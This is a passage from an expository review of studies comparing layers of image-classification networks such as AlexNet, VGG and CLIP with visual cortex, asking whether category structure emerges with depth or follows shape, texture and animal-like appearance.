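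Measurement noise lowers the index for a brain region but not for a network. The researchers therefore made four noisy copies of each model, and increased the noise until the copies agreed with one another only as well as the four human participants did. Human IT had an index of 0.4. With the noise added, all 28 simpler models were below 0.16, and most were below 0.1. Without it, human IT was still significantly more categorical than every model, and monkey IT was more categorical than all but three.

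### The eight layers of AlexNet

AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer outputs one score for each label. The table gives the tau-a between each layer's RDM and three brain RDMs.

| AlexNet layer | Human IT | Monkey IT | Human early visual cortex |
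|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 (convolutional) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 3 (convolutional) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 4 (convolutional) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 (convolutional) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6 (fully connected) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 7 (fully connected) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 8 (label scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The match with human IT rises up to layer 7, while the match with early visual cortex peaks at layer 2 and then declines. Layers 4 and 5 score 0.17 on human IT, the same as the combination of 27 simple models. AlexNet outperforms that combination only in its fully connected layers, and even layer 7 stays just below the noise ceiling.

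The category fit follows a similar pattern. Category divisions appear gradually across AlexNet's layers, but all eight layers have a significantly lower categoricality index than human or monkey IT.

Layer 7 also separates human from animal faces, and artificial from natural objects, more strongly than IT does. IT puts more weight on separating animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte suggest that this may partly explain the low index, because half of their images were animate. Of the 4,560 pairs of images, 2,304 cross the animate–inanimate line and at most 576 can cross the line between natural and artificial objects, so a layer can raise its index less by stressing the natural–artificial division.

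The training task does not directly require AlexNet to separate animals from objects. The correct output for a photograph is a 1 for its own label and a 0 for the other 999, so the correct outputs for a dog and a cat are as far apart as those for a dog and a teapot. If a network's outputs were perfect, their RDM for images with different labels would have no animate–inanimate division. Real label scores are less clear-cut, but this property of the task may help explain why the match with IT falls from 0.24 to 0.13 in the last step.

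### Readable at 96%, but less categorical than IT

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also trained linear classifiers to tell animate from inanimate images. They trained on 88 of the 96 photographs and tested on the other eight, repeating this until they had tested all 96. Although layer 7 is less categorical than IT, a classifier using it was right 96% of the time, compared with 76% for one using the combination of simple models.

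Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that within each category, the patterns in a layer vary independently in 1,000 directions, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The average animal and the average object are 6 units apart in one direction and don't differ in the other 999. A classifier that uses only that one direction, with its boundary halfway, will be wrong for about one image in 700. But the squared distance between two images adds up the squared differences in all 1,000 directions, so it averages 2,000 for images of the same category and 2,036 for images of different categories. With equal numbers of animals and objects, a category matrix would explain only about 4% of the variance in these squared distances.

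Multiplying every value in the one informative direction by 10 doesn't change the information in the layer. The classifier does no better, because animals and objects overlap as much as before, but the category matrix now explains about 68% of the variance.

The researchers tried something like this on AlexNet, using 884 separate images to train three linear classifiers on layer 7. One classifier separated animate from inanimate, one separated faces from everything else, and one separated bodies from everything else. For each of the 96 test images, a classifier produces one number showing which side of the boundary the image is on and how far from it. The researchers used these numbers as new features. The animate–inanimate number alone had a tau-a of 0.25 with human IT, about the same as all of layer 7.

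They then fitted eleven weights, one for each of the eight layers and three classifiers, to bring the combined RDM as close as possible to human IT. As in the earlier weighted analyses, they tested the fit on held-out images. The tau-a rose to 0.38, well inside the noise ceiling, and the categoricality index no longer differed significantly from that of IT. The match with monkey IT rose to 0.40, even though the weights were fitted to human data.

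Because the classifiers were linear, layer 7 must already have contained the information they extracted, but that information had too little weight in the layer's own distances. The same procedure did not help the combined simple model, whose score fell from 0.17 to 0.13. This makes the AlexNet result more convincing, because it suggests that emphasising the right categories isn't enough to match IT if the underlying features are poor.

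The researchers acknowledge that they chose the three divisions because IT was known to stress them, so the result can't explain why IT stresses these rather than, for example, the division between human and animal faces. Reaching the noise ceiling means only that any remaining difference can't be detected with data from four people.

In the study, how accurately a classifier could read out animacy was only loosely related to how well the RDM matched an animate–inanimate matrix. Across the 28 simpler models and the first seven layers of AlexNet, the correlation between the two was 0.38. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with similarity to human IT, at 0.75.

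### From feature labels to category labels

The ten category matrices can't show what AlexNet's early layers represent instead of category. In 2017, Jozwik and colleagues tested both feature and category hypotheses, which they built from volunteers' labels. Fifteen volunteers described the 92 photographs by their visible features, such as "eye", and by their categories, such as "animal", producing 212 feature labels and 197 category labels. Another 14 volunteers judged which labels applied to which photographs. After the team merged labels that nearly always went together, 120 feature dimensions and 114 category dimensions remained.

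Each dimension gives a matrix in which two photographs are at distance 1 if the label fits only one of them, and 0 otherwise. The features covered object parts, colours, textures and contours. The categories ranged from narrow, such as "great dane", to broad, such as "organism/living".

The team compared these hypotheses with the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, a similar 16-layer network from 2014. In both networks, the convolutional layers correlated more strongly with features than with categories, while the fully connected layers showed the opposite pattern. The gap between features and categories also seemed to shrink from one convolutional layer to the next. Contours matched the convolutional layers fairly consistently, whereas object parts matched the late convolutional layers best. Parts are a plausible intermediate stage because an eye, for example, is both visible in the picture and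 good evidence of an animal.

This is less direct evidence than it looks that features give way to categories with depth, because the team had weighted all the matrices to fit human similarity judgments before comparing them. Sixteen people had arranged the photographs on a screen so that similar objects lay close together, and all but one said afterwards that they had arranged them by category. The team then gave more weight to the network units, feature maps and labels that helped to reproduce these arrangements.

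The result therefore doesn't describe the layers' own distances, because weighting can amplify a few units that respond to animals. The team also fitted both the layers and the labels to the same judgments, which may be part of why the two resemble each other. Weighting probably doesn't explain the whole shift, since the early layers were weighted too and still matched the features better. The shift shows that later layers are a better basis for building a human-like arrangement by category, which is closer to the 96% classifier result than to a claim about what dominates a layer.

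The output layer illustrates how much the weighting matters. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that AlexNet's label scores matched IT poorly. In the later study, the weighted label scores matched human judgments better than any other layer did, in both networks. The studies' different targets may explain part of this difference, but a regression on 1,000 label scores can also give more weight to those that separate animals from objects and less to those that mostly separate one kind of dog from another.

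Later layers within a network tend to be more categorical, but a network with more layers is not necessarily more categorical than one with fewer. VGG-16 has twice as many layers as AlexNet and makes fewer errors on ImageNet test images (its top prediction is wrong for 29.5% of them, against 42.6% for AlexNet), but it was no better at explaining the human judgments. After weighting, AlexNet's last layer showed the four groups that people formed (humans, other animals, natural objects and artificial objects), while only humans and natural objects stood out in VGG-16's last layer.

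No layer of either network explained the judgments as well as the weighted category labels did, and adding the late layers to those labels brought no improvement. Jozwik and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 ImageNet labels poorly match the categories that matter to people.

### Three claims about depth

As a summary of such results, "category emerges in the later layers" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

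The claim that category structure grows with depth can mean that a classifier can read category out of the later layers. This is clearly true of animacy in AlexNet's layer 7. It is the weakest form of the claim, because Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte point out that even pixels or colour histograms allow such a readout if the animals in an image set differ in colour from the objects. A high score in a late layer is informative only when compared with the score of an earlier layer or a simple model, such as the 76% for the combination of 27 models.

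It can also mean that category explains some of the variance in a layer's distances, which a category matrix or the categoricality index tests. Successful readout does not imply this. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) recorded from four grids of 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of three epilepsy patients, who looked at 54 images that combined six categories with nine types of shape. In the spiking activity from all four grids, the distances correlated significantly with shape but not with category. Linear classifiers could still identify the category from every grid, even where the responses seemed to depend entirely on shape.

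Pairs from different categories can also be further apart on average than pairs from the same category even when no straight boundary separates the categories. This happens, for example, if the animals form a tight cluster and the objects form a ring around it.

Finally, it can mean that category is the main way a layer arranges its images. A significant match with a category matrix is not enough to show this. Category also has to be compared with everything else that might arrange the images, above all shape and texture, which often go together with it. AlexNet's layer 7 seems less organised around animacy than IT, which separates animate from inanimate images more strongly and has a higher index overall. Even in human IT, where the index is 0.4, finer differences and noise account for more than half of the variance in the measured distances. Calling category the "main" axis of IT can therefore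 mean only that it is the largest single division, not that it accounts for most of the arrangement.

### Evidence from newer studies

The third claim is easier to believe if the groups appear without category matrices, as they did in the 92-image study's unlabelled arrangement of pictures in IT. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, took a similar approach to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, estimating how densely images are packed in different parts of a layer's space. A peak in density means that many images produce similar activations, and finding one doesn't require knowing what the images show.

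They found a single broad peak in the early layers, so any grouping in the pixels had disappeared. In later layers, separate peaks formed in the order of the category hierarchy, broad groups before narrow ones. Peaks for single ImageNet categories appeared quite suddenly, and only close to the output. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) restates these findings and describes how an image's neighbours change from layer to layer. At first they are mainly simple pictures with elementary geometric shapes. Later they are images that share broad attributes, and at the end they are images with the same label.

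These results support the view that category structure grows with depth, but not steadily. A researcher who samples only a few layers could easily miss the step at which single categories separate. The results also qualify the point about perfect outputs, because the peaks of related categories lie near one another even in the output layer. Real networks therefore keep some similarity between related labels, although the training task treats all labels as equally different.

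*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined one convolutional layer of a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The labels don't include "animal" or "vehicle", but the classes' average response patterns were more similar within each of these groups than between them. The mean cosine similarity was 0.85 among the six animal classes, 0.86 among the four vehicle classes, and 0.72 between animal and vehicle classes, where identical patterns would score 1. The most similar pair was cat and dog, at 0.97, and the least similar was airplane and frog, at 0.59. These figures probably make the division look sharper than it is for individual images, because averaging over a class removes the differences between its members. They also can't show whether the division grows with depth, because they come from only one layer.

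How strong category structure appears depends on which categories the researcher tests. In a side analysis, *Neural computations in prosopagnosia* (Faghel-Soubeyrand, Richoz and colleagues, 2024), a study of a patient who can't recognise faces, compared network layers with category matrices for 49 images, 24 of which were faces. Fine distinctions, such as the gender of a face, gave lower correlations than broad ones, while images other than faces stood further apart in the last layers. Researchers who report that category structure grows with depth should therefore specify the level of category they mean.

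Most of these studies used convolutional networks. Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, also tested vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Their hypothesis matrix was graded, unlike a category matrix. They took 1,150 photographs of everyday scenes, each captioned by five people, turned the captions into lists of numbers with a language model, and filled the matrix with the distances between these lists. Two photographs of dogs would be close together, but closer if both dogs were playing with a toy.

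In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, the match with the captions rose roughly linearly from the first layers to the last. In some of the transformers, it peaked in the later-middle layers and then dropped. The match was also higher in networks trained on captions rather than category labels, mostly in the later layers, which is relevant to whether labels are necessary at all. AlexNet's match with IT also fell at the output, but that layer has one unit for each label. The transformer results suggest that a decline in the last layers may be more common than a simple account of growth with depth implies.

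*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent layer-by-layer test, and it used categories for which the networks had no labels. Its 5,640 images showed textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". The study tested twelve convolutional networks trained on ImageNet objects, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, at five depths each. It computed distances from Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature maps responds at the same places in an image, but not where those places are. This suits textures because they look much the same all over.

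The team used a clustering procedure to divide the images into 47 groups, rather than correlating the RDMs with a category matrix, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. Perfect agreement would give 5.5 bits. For most of the networks, the score rose with depth and was highest in the last layer tested, but it never exceeded about 2.7 bits. At that level, knowing an image's group still leaves about as much uncertainty about its class as a choice among seven equally likely classes.

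The limit may come partly from the Gram matrices, and de Paolis and colleagues plan to try more refined measures. The networks were trained on object labels, not texture labels, but their later layers still separated "striped" from "blotchy" better than their earlier layers did. Category structure can therefore grow with depth even for categories that are not in the training labels, and a late layer that groups animals together may do so partly because of the texture of their fur.

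## Is it category, or the shape and texture that go with it?

Besides fur, most animals have legs, a face and a rounded outline, and few tools have any of these. A category matrix fits every layer whose distances are larger between categories than within them, whatever the reason. In the earlier set of 32 images, where most animals were round and most objects long, a layer that responded only to roundness would correlate with the category matrix at 0.55.

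Studies of the brain face the same problem. Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) discuss findings that a brain region's apparent preference for a category may depend on simpler visual features in *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*. A common reply, as in the 92-image study, is to show that a few image descriptors don't reproduce the categories. Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) object in *Dissociations and Associations between Shape and Category Representations* that such descriptors never capture the visual features fully. A better control is to choose images in which appearance and category don't go together.

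### Snakes paired with ropes

Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, used photographs of eight animals and eight inanimate objects. They sorted these into four sets of similar shape, each with two animals and two objects. One set, for example, included a snake and a rope. All the photographs were grey and had the same brightness and contrast.

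Sorting by eye reflects only what the experimenters think looks alike, so the team also measured visual similarity. In a search task, people looked at a grid of 16 pictures, 15 showing the same object, and pressed a key to report which side the odd one was on. Similar objects take longer to tell apart, so the team used the inverse of the response time as the distance between two objects. They ran the task with whole photographs, with outlines alone, and with round patches from the middle of each picture, which keep the texture but not the outline. Within a shape set, people found an object among others of its own category as quickly as among objects of the other category, so the matching had worked.

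The team then ran a regression on fMRI responses from 17 people, using one matrix for category and one for search times as predictors. Search times explained the distances between activity patterns across much of visual cortex. In a few smaller areas, including part of the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain, category explained variance that search times did not. The team still found such areas when they entered outline and texture as separate predictors. But the texture patches covered only about a fifth of each picture, so the regression can't remove texture differences in the rest of it.

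The strength of the responses showed a similar pattern for most pairs. In regions that prefer animals or objects, six of the eight animals differed reliably from their inanimate partners. The difference between the ladybird and the computer mouse was not quite significant, and the snail and the bun showed no difference. Proklova and colleagues suspect this is because people often come across snail shells as empty objects.

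### Six categories in nine shapes

Bracci and Op de Beeck varied shape and category independently across a larger set of 54 grey photographs, which Bougou and colleagues later showed to their patients. The set has one photograph for each combination of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles, and tools) and nine types of shape, so an object's shape type gives no clue to its category.

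The researchers asked 16 people to arrange the photographs on a screen, once by perceived shape and once by meaning, and built the matrices from these arrangements instead of filling them with zeros and ones. The two matrices correlated at −0.01. In fMRI data from 14 other people, early visual areas matched rated shape but not rated category. Regions in the occipital and temporal lobes that respond to objects, faces, bodies or hands matched both. The further forward a region lay in the brain, the more its distances followed category relative to shape, with a correlation of 0.76 across regions.

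The category division that fitted best varied by brain region. In the regions for object recognition, it was a matrix separating animate from inanimate objects. In parietal and frontal regions, a matrix separating objects that people perform actions with (tools, instruments and sports articles) from everything else fitted better. A match with the six-category ratings can't distinguish between these two divisions.

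The study also compared two shape matrices, one measuring how far the silhouettes overlapped pixel by pixel and the other containing the shape ratings. The two correlated at only 0.25. People put long objects together whether they stood upright or lay flat, but an upright bar and a flat one share few pixels. Regions towards the back of the brain matched the silhouettes more closely, and regions further forward matched the ratings. Across the 12 regions sensitive to shape, those that matched rated shape more than silhouettes also tended to match category better (r = 0.74). Shape and category therefore seem to be related in the brain even when they are separated in the images.

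### Silhouettes without texture

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) ran the same 54 photographs through three convolutional networks trained to label ImageNet photographs: CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19 (a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16) and GoogLeNet (a 22-layer network from 2014). At the output, the distances between photographs correlated with rated shape at 0.3 to 0.4, nearly as high as disagreement among the raters allows. Much simpler models, such as a pixel comparison, also matched rated shape, but only the three deep networks matched rated category.

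When Kubilius and colleagues plotted GoogLeNet's output on a plane, natural and man-made objects separated almost completely, although the network's labels covered only 23 of the 54 objects. They speculate that related objects, such as a flute and a guitar, appear together in training photographs often enough for a network to learn the association.

The researchers then replaced the photographs with silhouettes, which have no colour, shading or texture. The match with the category ratings was about as high as before, so texture inside the object can't be necessary for it. The networks may still use texture, however. On a separate set of 61 drawings of everyday objects, naming accuracy fell by about 15% without colour and by a further 30% when only silhouettes remained.

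The silhouette result also shows a limit of the image set. If silhouettes alone produce category structure, their outlines must carry information about category, even though the nine shape types do not. A shape type describes only an object's overall form. A snake and a flute may both be long and thin, but a snake's edge curves and tapers while a flute's is straight. The design controls for overall form but not for these differences in outline.

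### Four networks and two image sets

*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of the four-way comparison between shape, category, network and brain. They added a fourth network, the 50-layer ImageNet network ResNet50, and a second image set. Set A contains 32 grey photographs, half of animals and half of other things. Half of each group are long like a bar and half are compact like a blob, so an animal can be compared with a non-animal of similar shape, such as a slug with a wooden spoon or a guinea pig with a squash. Set B is the set of 54.

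To check the images, the team trained a linear classifier on the images' GIST descriptors and tested it on categories in shapes that were not in the training data. Its accuracy for category was 37.5% in Set A, where chance was 50%, and 10% in Set B, where chance was about 17%. Its accuracy for shape was 87.5% in Set A and 69% in Set B. GIST features can thus be used to identify the shapes but not the categories.

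As in the earlier work, people then arranged the images by shape and by meaning, with four people for Set A and 16 for Set B. The resulting shape and meaning matrices were unrelated in Set B but correlated at 0.48 in Set A, so the team used partial correlation for Set A.

In the first layer of most networks, the distances already correlated significantly with rated shape, at 0.12 to 0.24 in Set A and 0.24 to 0.36 in Set B. The correlation with category stayed at or below the significance threshold through most layers. It rose only in the last few and peaked in the final one, in all four networks and both image sets. The table gives the Spearman correlations for that final layer, before the step that converts label scores into probabilities.

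| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Some ranges in the paper's text do not match these values. The text gives category correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 for Set A, but ResNet50's is 0.22. It also gives shape correlations of 0.32 to 0.36 for Set B, but those for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet are lower. The first discrepancy matters more because it makes the result for animals and objects look more uniform across networks than it is.

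The final layer still reflects shape as well as category. In four of the eight comparisons, its correlation with shape is higher than its correlation with category. In Set A, every network matches shape better in its last layer than in its first. Even the highest category correlation, GoogLeNet's 0.42, corresponds to only about 18% of the variance that rated shape does not explain.

Zeman and colleagues describe shape and category as following opposite trends, but the statistics support this only in some cases. They tested whether the two correlations change with depth at different rates. The difference was significant for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet in Set A, and for CaffeNet alone in Set B. The test may have missed real differences because it fits straight lines across the layers, and a straight line describes a sudden rise at the end poorly. In all the networks, the correlation with category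 rises late.

The two network papers also conflict. The Set B results for CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet come from Kubilius and colleagues, who described the match with category as much weaker than the match with shape. In the table, this is true only of CaffeNet. The two papers may have treated different layers as the last one. Whatever the reason, the evidence that both properties are present in the output of these networks is stronger than the evidence for which one dominates.

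In the human data for Set A, the correlation with category, given as a percentage, rose from −6% in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to 40% in the front part of ventral temporal cortex (VTC), the human counterpart of much of monkey IT. The correlation with shape fell from 18% to 10%. Category was clearly ahead of shape in front VTC, but not in the final layers of three of the four networks. In Set B, the correlations in front VTC were 6% for category and 4% for shape, which is not a reliable difference. The size of the category effect therefore depends a good deal on whether the images contrast animals with everything else or include six categories.

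### What happens to simpler features

Bar-like and blob-like are fairly abstract descriptions. Simpler visual features might fade as category information appears, or they might persist alongside it. Feature matrices are one way to test which happens.

The choice of matrix determines what "simple" means. A pixel matrix compares brightness at each point, so a black cat and a white cat in the same pose are far apart. In a silhouette matrix, those two cats are identical, but shifting one sideways makes them different. GIST records location only roughly, so a small shift matters less. A model of V1 passes the picture through Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of one orientation and spatial frequency (the number of stripes in a given width) at one place.

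Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes to separate pixels from perceived shape. Each shape had one of three overall proportions (upright, square or flat) and one of three styles (spiky, smooth or made of cubes). Two shapes of the same proportions share many pixels, but people group them by style. In all three networks, deeper layers matched people's judgments better, and the match with the pixel matrix dropped abruptly in the upper layers. A second set, of 36 unfamiliar characters in six invented fonts, gave a similar result at the output, where the deep networks explained as much of the human ratings as the noise allowed. The simple models matched only the physical form.

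The same paper notes that a classifier could easily learn to sort the nine shapes by style from the output of a simple Gabor filter model. Training therefore seems to make perceived shape more prominent rather than add it.

This looks like higher-level features replacing low-level ones. Guest and Love (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in their preprint, *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*. They tested a later version of GoogLeNet with 81 striped patches that varied in orientation and spatial frequency. For each layer, they used principal components analysis, rather than hypothesis matrices, to find the directions along which the responses varied most. They then compared the first two directions with the two properties of the stripes. The directions matched both properties at every layer, including the last.

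Guest and Love then presented a patch on the left of the image and measured how similar each layer's response was to its responses to all 81 patches on the right. If a layer represents the stripes precisely, the identical patch on the right should produce the most similar response. The deeper the layer, the closer it came to this. They concluded that even orientation and spatial frequency are better represented in deeper layers, and that shape dominates there only relative to other features.

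The second test favours late layers because their responses depend less on position. Each early unit responds to one small part of the image, so a patch on the left and its copy on the right activate different units. The two patterns of activity may have almost nothing in common, even though each specifies the orientation exactly. The experiment shows that late layers represent orientation and spatial frequency in a form that changes little with position, but not that early layers represent them poorly.

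The images matter too. When patches differ only in their stripes, orientation and spatial frequency are likely to account for much of the variation in any layer that responds to them. Photographs also differ in shape, texture and content, so the same sensitivity to stripes might make up only a small part of the distances. The two papers are therefore compatible, because pixel overlap can lose its influence on a layer's distances while information about orientation remains available.

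Guest and Love then asked which kind of representation animals use. Pigeons had learned to sort heart scans into normal and abnormal. They did best when trained and tested on colour scans, less well when trained and tested on grey scans, and worst when trained on colour and tested on grey. A model of category learning reproduced this order when its inputs came from the network's lowest layers. The pigeons may have relied on something close to the pixels, although a match in the order of three conditions is weak evidence.

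### Dots, number and the features that go with number

Images with more dots usually also have more total edge and a wider spread, so number is hard to separate from other visual features, much as category is. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) tested several feature matrices against each other to see which of these properties a network represents. They trained networks with two hidden layers to model unlabelled images of white dots on black, and examined them after one pass through the training images ("young") and after 200 passes ("mature").

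The analysis used 27 combinations of number, dot size and spacing, and averaged the activation patterns for ten images of each. In each feature matrix, the distance between two combinations was the difference between the logarithms of their values for that feature. The table shows the match with the deepest hidden layer, measured by Kendall's tau-a.

| Feature | Young network | Mature network |
|---|---|---|
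| Convex hull (the area inside a tight boundary around all the dots) | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Total perimeter of the dots | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Number of dots | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The hidden layer's match with number dropped from 0.51 to 0.33, and number drew level with total perimeter only because the other matches fell further. Meanwhile, a linear classifier on top of the layer became better at judging which of two images had more dots. Testolin and colleagues believe that training disentangled the features, making number easier to separate from the rest, which would explain both results. If the layer mainly follows the convex hull early in training, it will also match number, because the two properties tend to rise together. Once the layer represents them more separately, each matrix can account for less of the layer's overall pattern.

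The paper also reports that the correlation rose with all the feature matrices, which does not fit the three features in the table. The analysis covers only the deepest hidden layer, so it is evidence about training rather than depth. It shows why a falling match with a matrix need not mean that a network has lost the feature. Because the features overlap, simple correlations cannot show whether it has, and partial correlations would have helped.

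### Independent of which shape?

The controls for category rule out different explanations. In human cortex, the effect of category remains both when shapes are closely matched and when measured outline and texture are removed. In the last layers of four convolutional networks, it remains for images where neither GIST descriptors nor an object's general shape predicts its category. In three of those networks, it also remains when all texture is removed. None of these tests removes every detail of outline that tends to go with a category.

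In Set A, both animals and objects are divided between bars and blobs. In a balanced set of this size, matrices of zeros and ones for shape and category would be almost unrelated, but the shape ratings correlated with category at 0.48. Either the raters noticed real resemblances among the animals that "bar" and "blob" leave out, such as legs, or knowing what the things were influenced how they judged the shapes.

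If the raters saw real resemblances in shape, controlling for shape is right. If their knowledge of the categories influenced their shape ratings, controlling for shape also removes some of the category effect, and the category scores for Set A are too low.

Imprecise ratings have the opposite effect, because controlling for them removes only part of the influence of shape. Suppose that the average of four raters correlates at 0.8 with the shape similarity that a very large group would report, and that the errors are unrelated to category. Suppose also that a layer correlates at 0.6 with this ideal measure of shape and is related to category only through it. Controlling for the imprecise ratings would still leave a partial correlation of 0.17 with category. This is close to ResNet50's 0.22 in Set A, but well below the 0.36 to 0.42 of the other three networks.

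The pattern across layers also counts against this explanation. The middle layers match rated shape but hardly match category. If the category scores only reflected shape, these layers should match category too. The shape explanation could still be right only if the last layers respond to a different kind of shape, such as the details of outline that survive in silhouettes, which these experiments don't rule out.

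Shape in a network also differs somewhat from shape as people see it. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021) tested whether VGG-16 is sensitive to three-dimensional form. People see two drawings as more different when a change in the lines alters the shape of a solid box than when the same change alters only a flat pattern. The paper reports no such effect in any layer of the network. A matrix of human shape ratings can therefore include aspects of shape that the network lacks and miss others that it uses.

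"Independent" also suggests that shape and category make separate contributions that add up. Recordings from human visual cortex suggest that the two often interact. Using the same 54 images, Bougou and colleagues found that 16% of 237 responsive recording sites were selective for shape alone and 3% for category alone. At 48% of the sites, the effect of one depended on the other. For example, a site might respond to animals, but only to those of certain shapes. They caution that some of these sites may just prefer a particular picture or texture.

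Zeman and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that the networks represent category independently of low-level shape, which is a weaker claim than independence from appearance. They also describe an idea from the 2017 review, a "feature-dependent categorical code", in which responses follow category through the visual features that define it or go along with it. The late layers of these networks fit that description at least as well as they fit an abstract code for category. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test objects such as dolls and statues, which have the features of an animal but are not alive.

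## Do networks and the brain draw the line between animate and inanimate in the same place?

A mug shaped like a cow has a face and legs but isn't alive, so it can help separate the effect of looking like an animal from the effect of being one. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used such objects in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior*. Their 27 photographs form nine sets of three: an animal, an ordinary object, and a "lookalike", which is the same kind of object made to resemble the animal. One set has a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The lookalikes match the ordinary objects in use, size and material but have eyes, mouths or limbs like the animals.

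### Cow, mug and cow-shaped mug

The team built two category matrices for these images. The animacy matrix groups the lookalikes with the ordinary objects, and the appearance matrix groups them with the animals. The matrices differ on the 162 pairs, out of 351, that combine a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object. They correlate at only 0.07, so a layer can fit one closely without fitting the other.

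For the human judgments, people arranged all the photographs on a screen by similarity, deciding for themselves what counted as similar. For the networks, the team used the last fully connected layer of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet labels.

| | Animacy matrix | Appearance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

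People and networks both grouped the cow mug with the mugs and earrings rather than with the cows and butterflies. People also gave some weight to appearance, but it had no detectable effect on the networks' distances.

The fMRI data, from 16 people, gave the opposite result. The appearance matrix fitted significantly better than the animacy matrix in both the back and the front of VTC. In the back, only the appearance matrix fitted. In the front, both did, and the responses distinguished lookalikes from real animals, but less clearly than from ordinary objects. V1 matched neither matrix.

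The participants' task in the scanner made no measurable difference. In some runs they answered "does this image depict a living animal?", and in others "does this image look like an animal?" For a cow mug, the correct answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Appearance fitted VTC better than animacy did during both tasks, so VTC grouped the cow mug with animals even when participants had to report that it wasn't one.

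Bracci and colleagues also compared each lookalike with its own animal and its own object. In front VTC, the response to a cow mug was closer to the response to a cow than to the responses to other animals, but it was not reliably closer to the response to a plain mug than to the responses to other objects. In the networks, the lookalike was closer to both its own animal and its own object. The last layer therefore still contains information about which animal a lookalike resembles, although its correlation with the appearance matrix is about zero. That matrix tests only whether lookalikes as a group lie near animals as a group.

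The networks' match with the animacy matrix is not good evidence that they represent being alive. ImageNet training rewards a network for labelling a mug correctly whatever its decoration, and the lookalikes are made of the same material as the ordinary objects. In both networks, the animacy matrix fitted better than the appearance matrix at every layer, including early ones that can respond only to fairly simple features. The lack of a match in V1 suggests that the simplest features are not enough to produce this result, but surface texture could still explain part of it.

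How much the networks differ from VTC depends on the layer chosen. The match with appearance rose to about 0.2 shortly before the end of each network and then fell back to zero. Comparing VTC with a slightly earlier layer would narrow the gap, but the network would still match animacy more closely than appearance.

### Attempts to change the networks' grouping

If networks group a cow mug with other mugs because of its texture, training a network to rely on shape should move the mug closer to the cows. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested this and several other explanations. They used 99 photographs, 33 each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects, including the 27 from the 2019 study. They started with AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which grouped lookalikes with objects, as the other two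 networks had.

For four of the alternatives, the team retrained AlexNet's last two layers. One learned to group lookalikes with animals, and another to group them with objects. A third learned to separate animals from objects without seeing any lookalikes, and a fourth learned to separate faces, bodies and objects.

The other alternatives changed more of the network or its training:

- AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the collection in which local texture no longer helps to identify objects. This training reduces the share of AlexNet's decisions that follow texture rather than shape from 57% to about 23%.
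- AlexNet trained on Ecoset, a collection with 565 categories chosen to reflect what matters in people's daily lives.
- AlexNet with added feedback connections, which the brain has in abundance.
- CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images together with text.

The table gives the correlations for the output layer, or for the last layer of the image encoder in the case of CLIP.

| Network | Animacy matrix | Appearance matrix |
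|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained, lookalikes with animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Retrained, lookalikes with objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained, animals and objects only | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained, faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, Stylized ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, Ecoset | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet with feedback | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |

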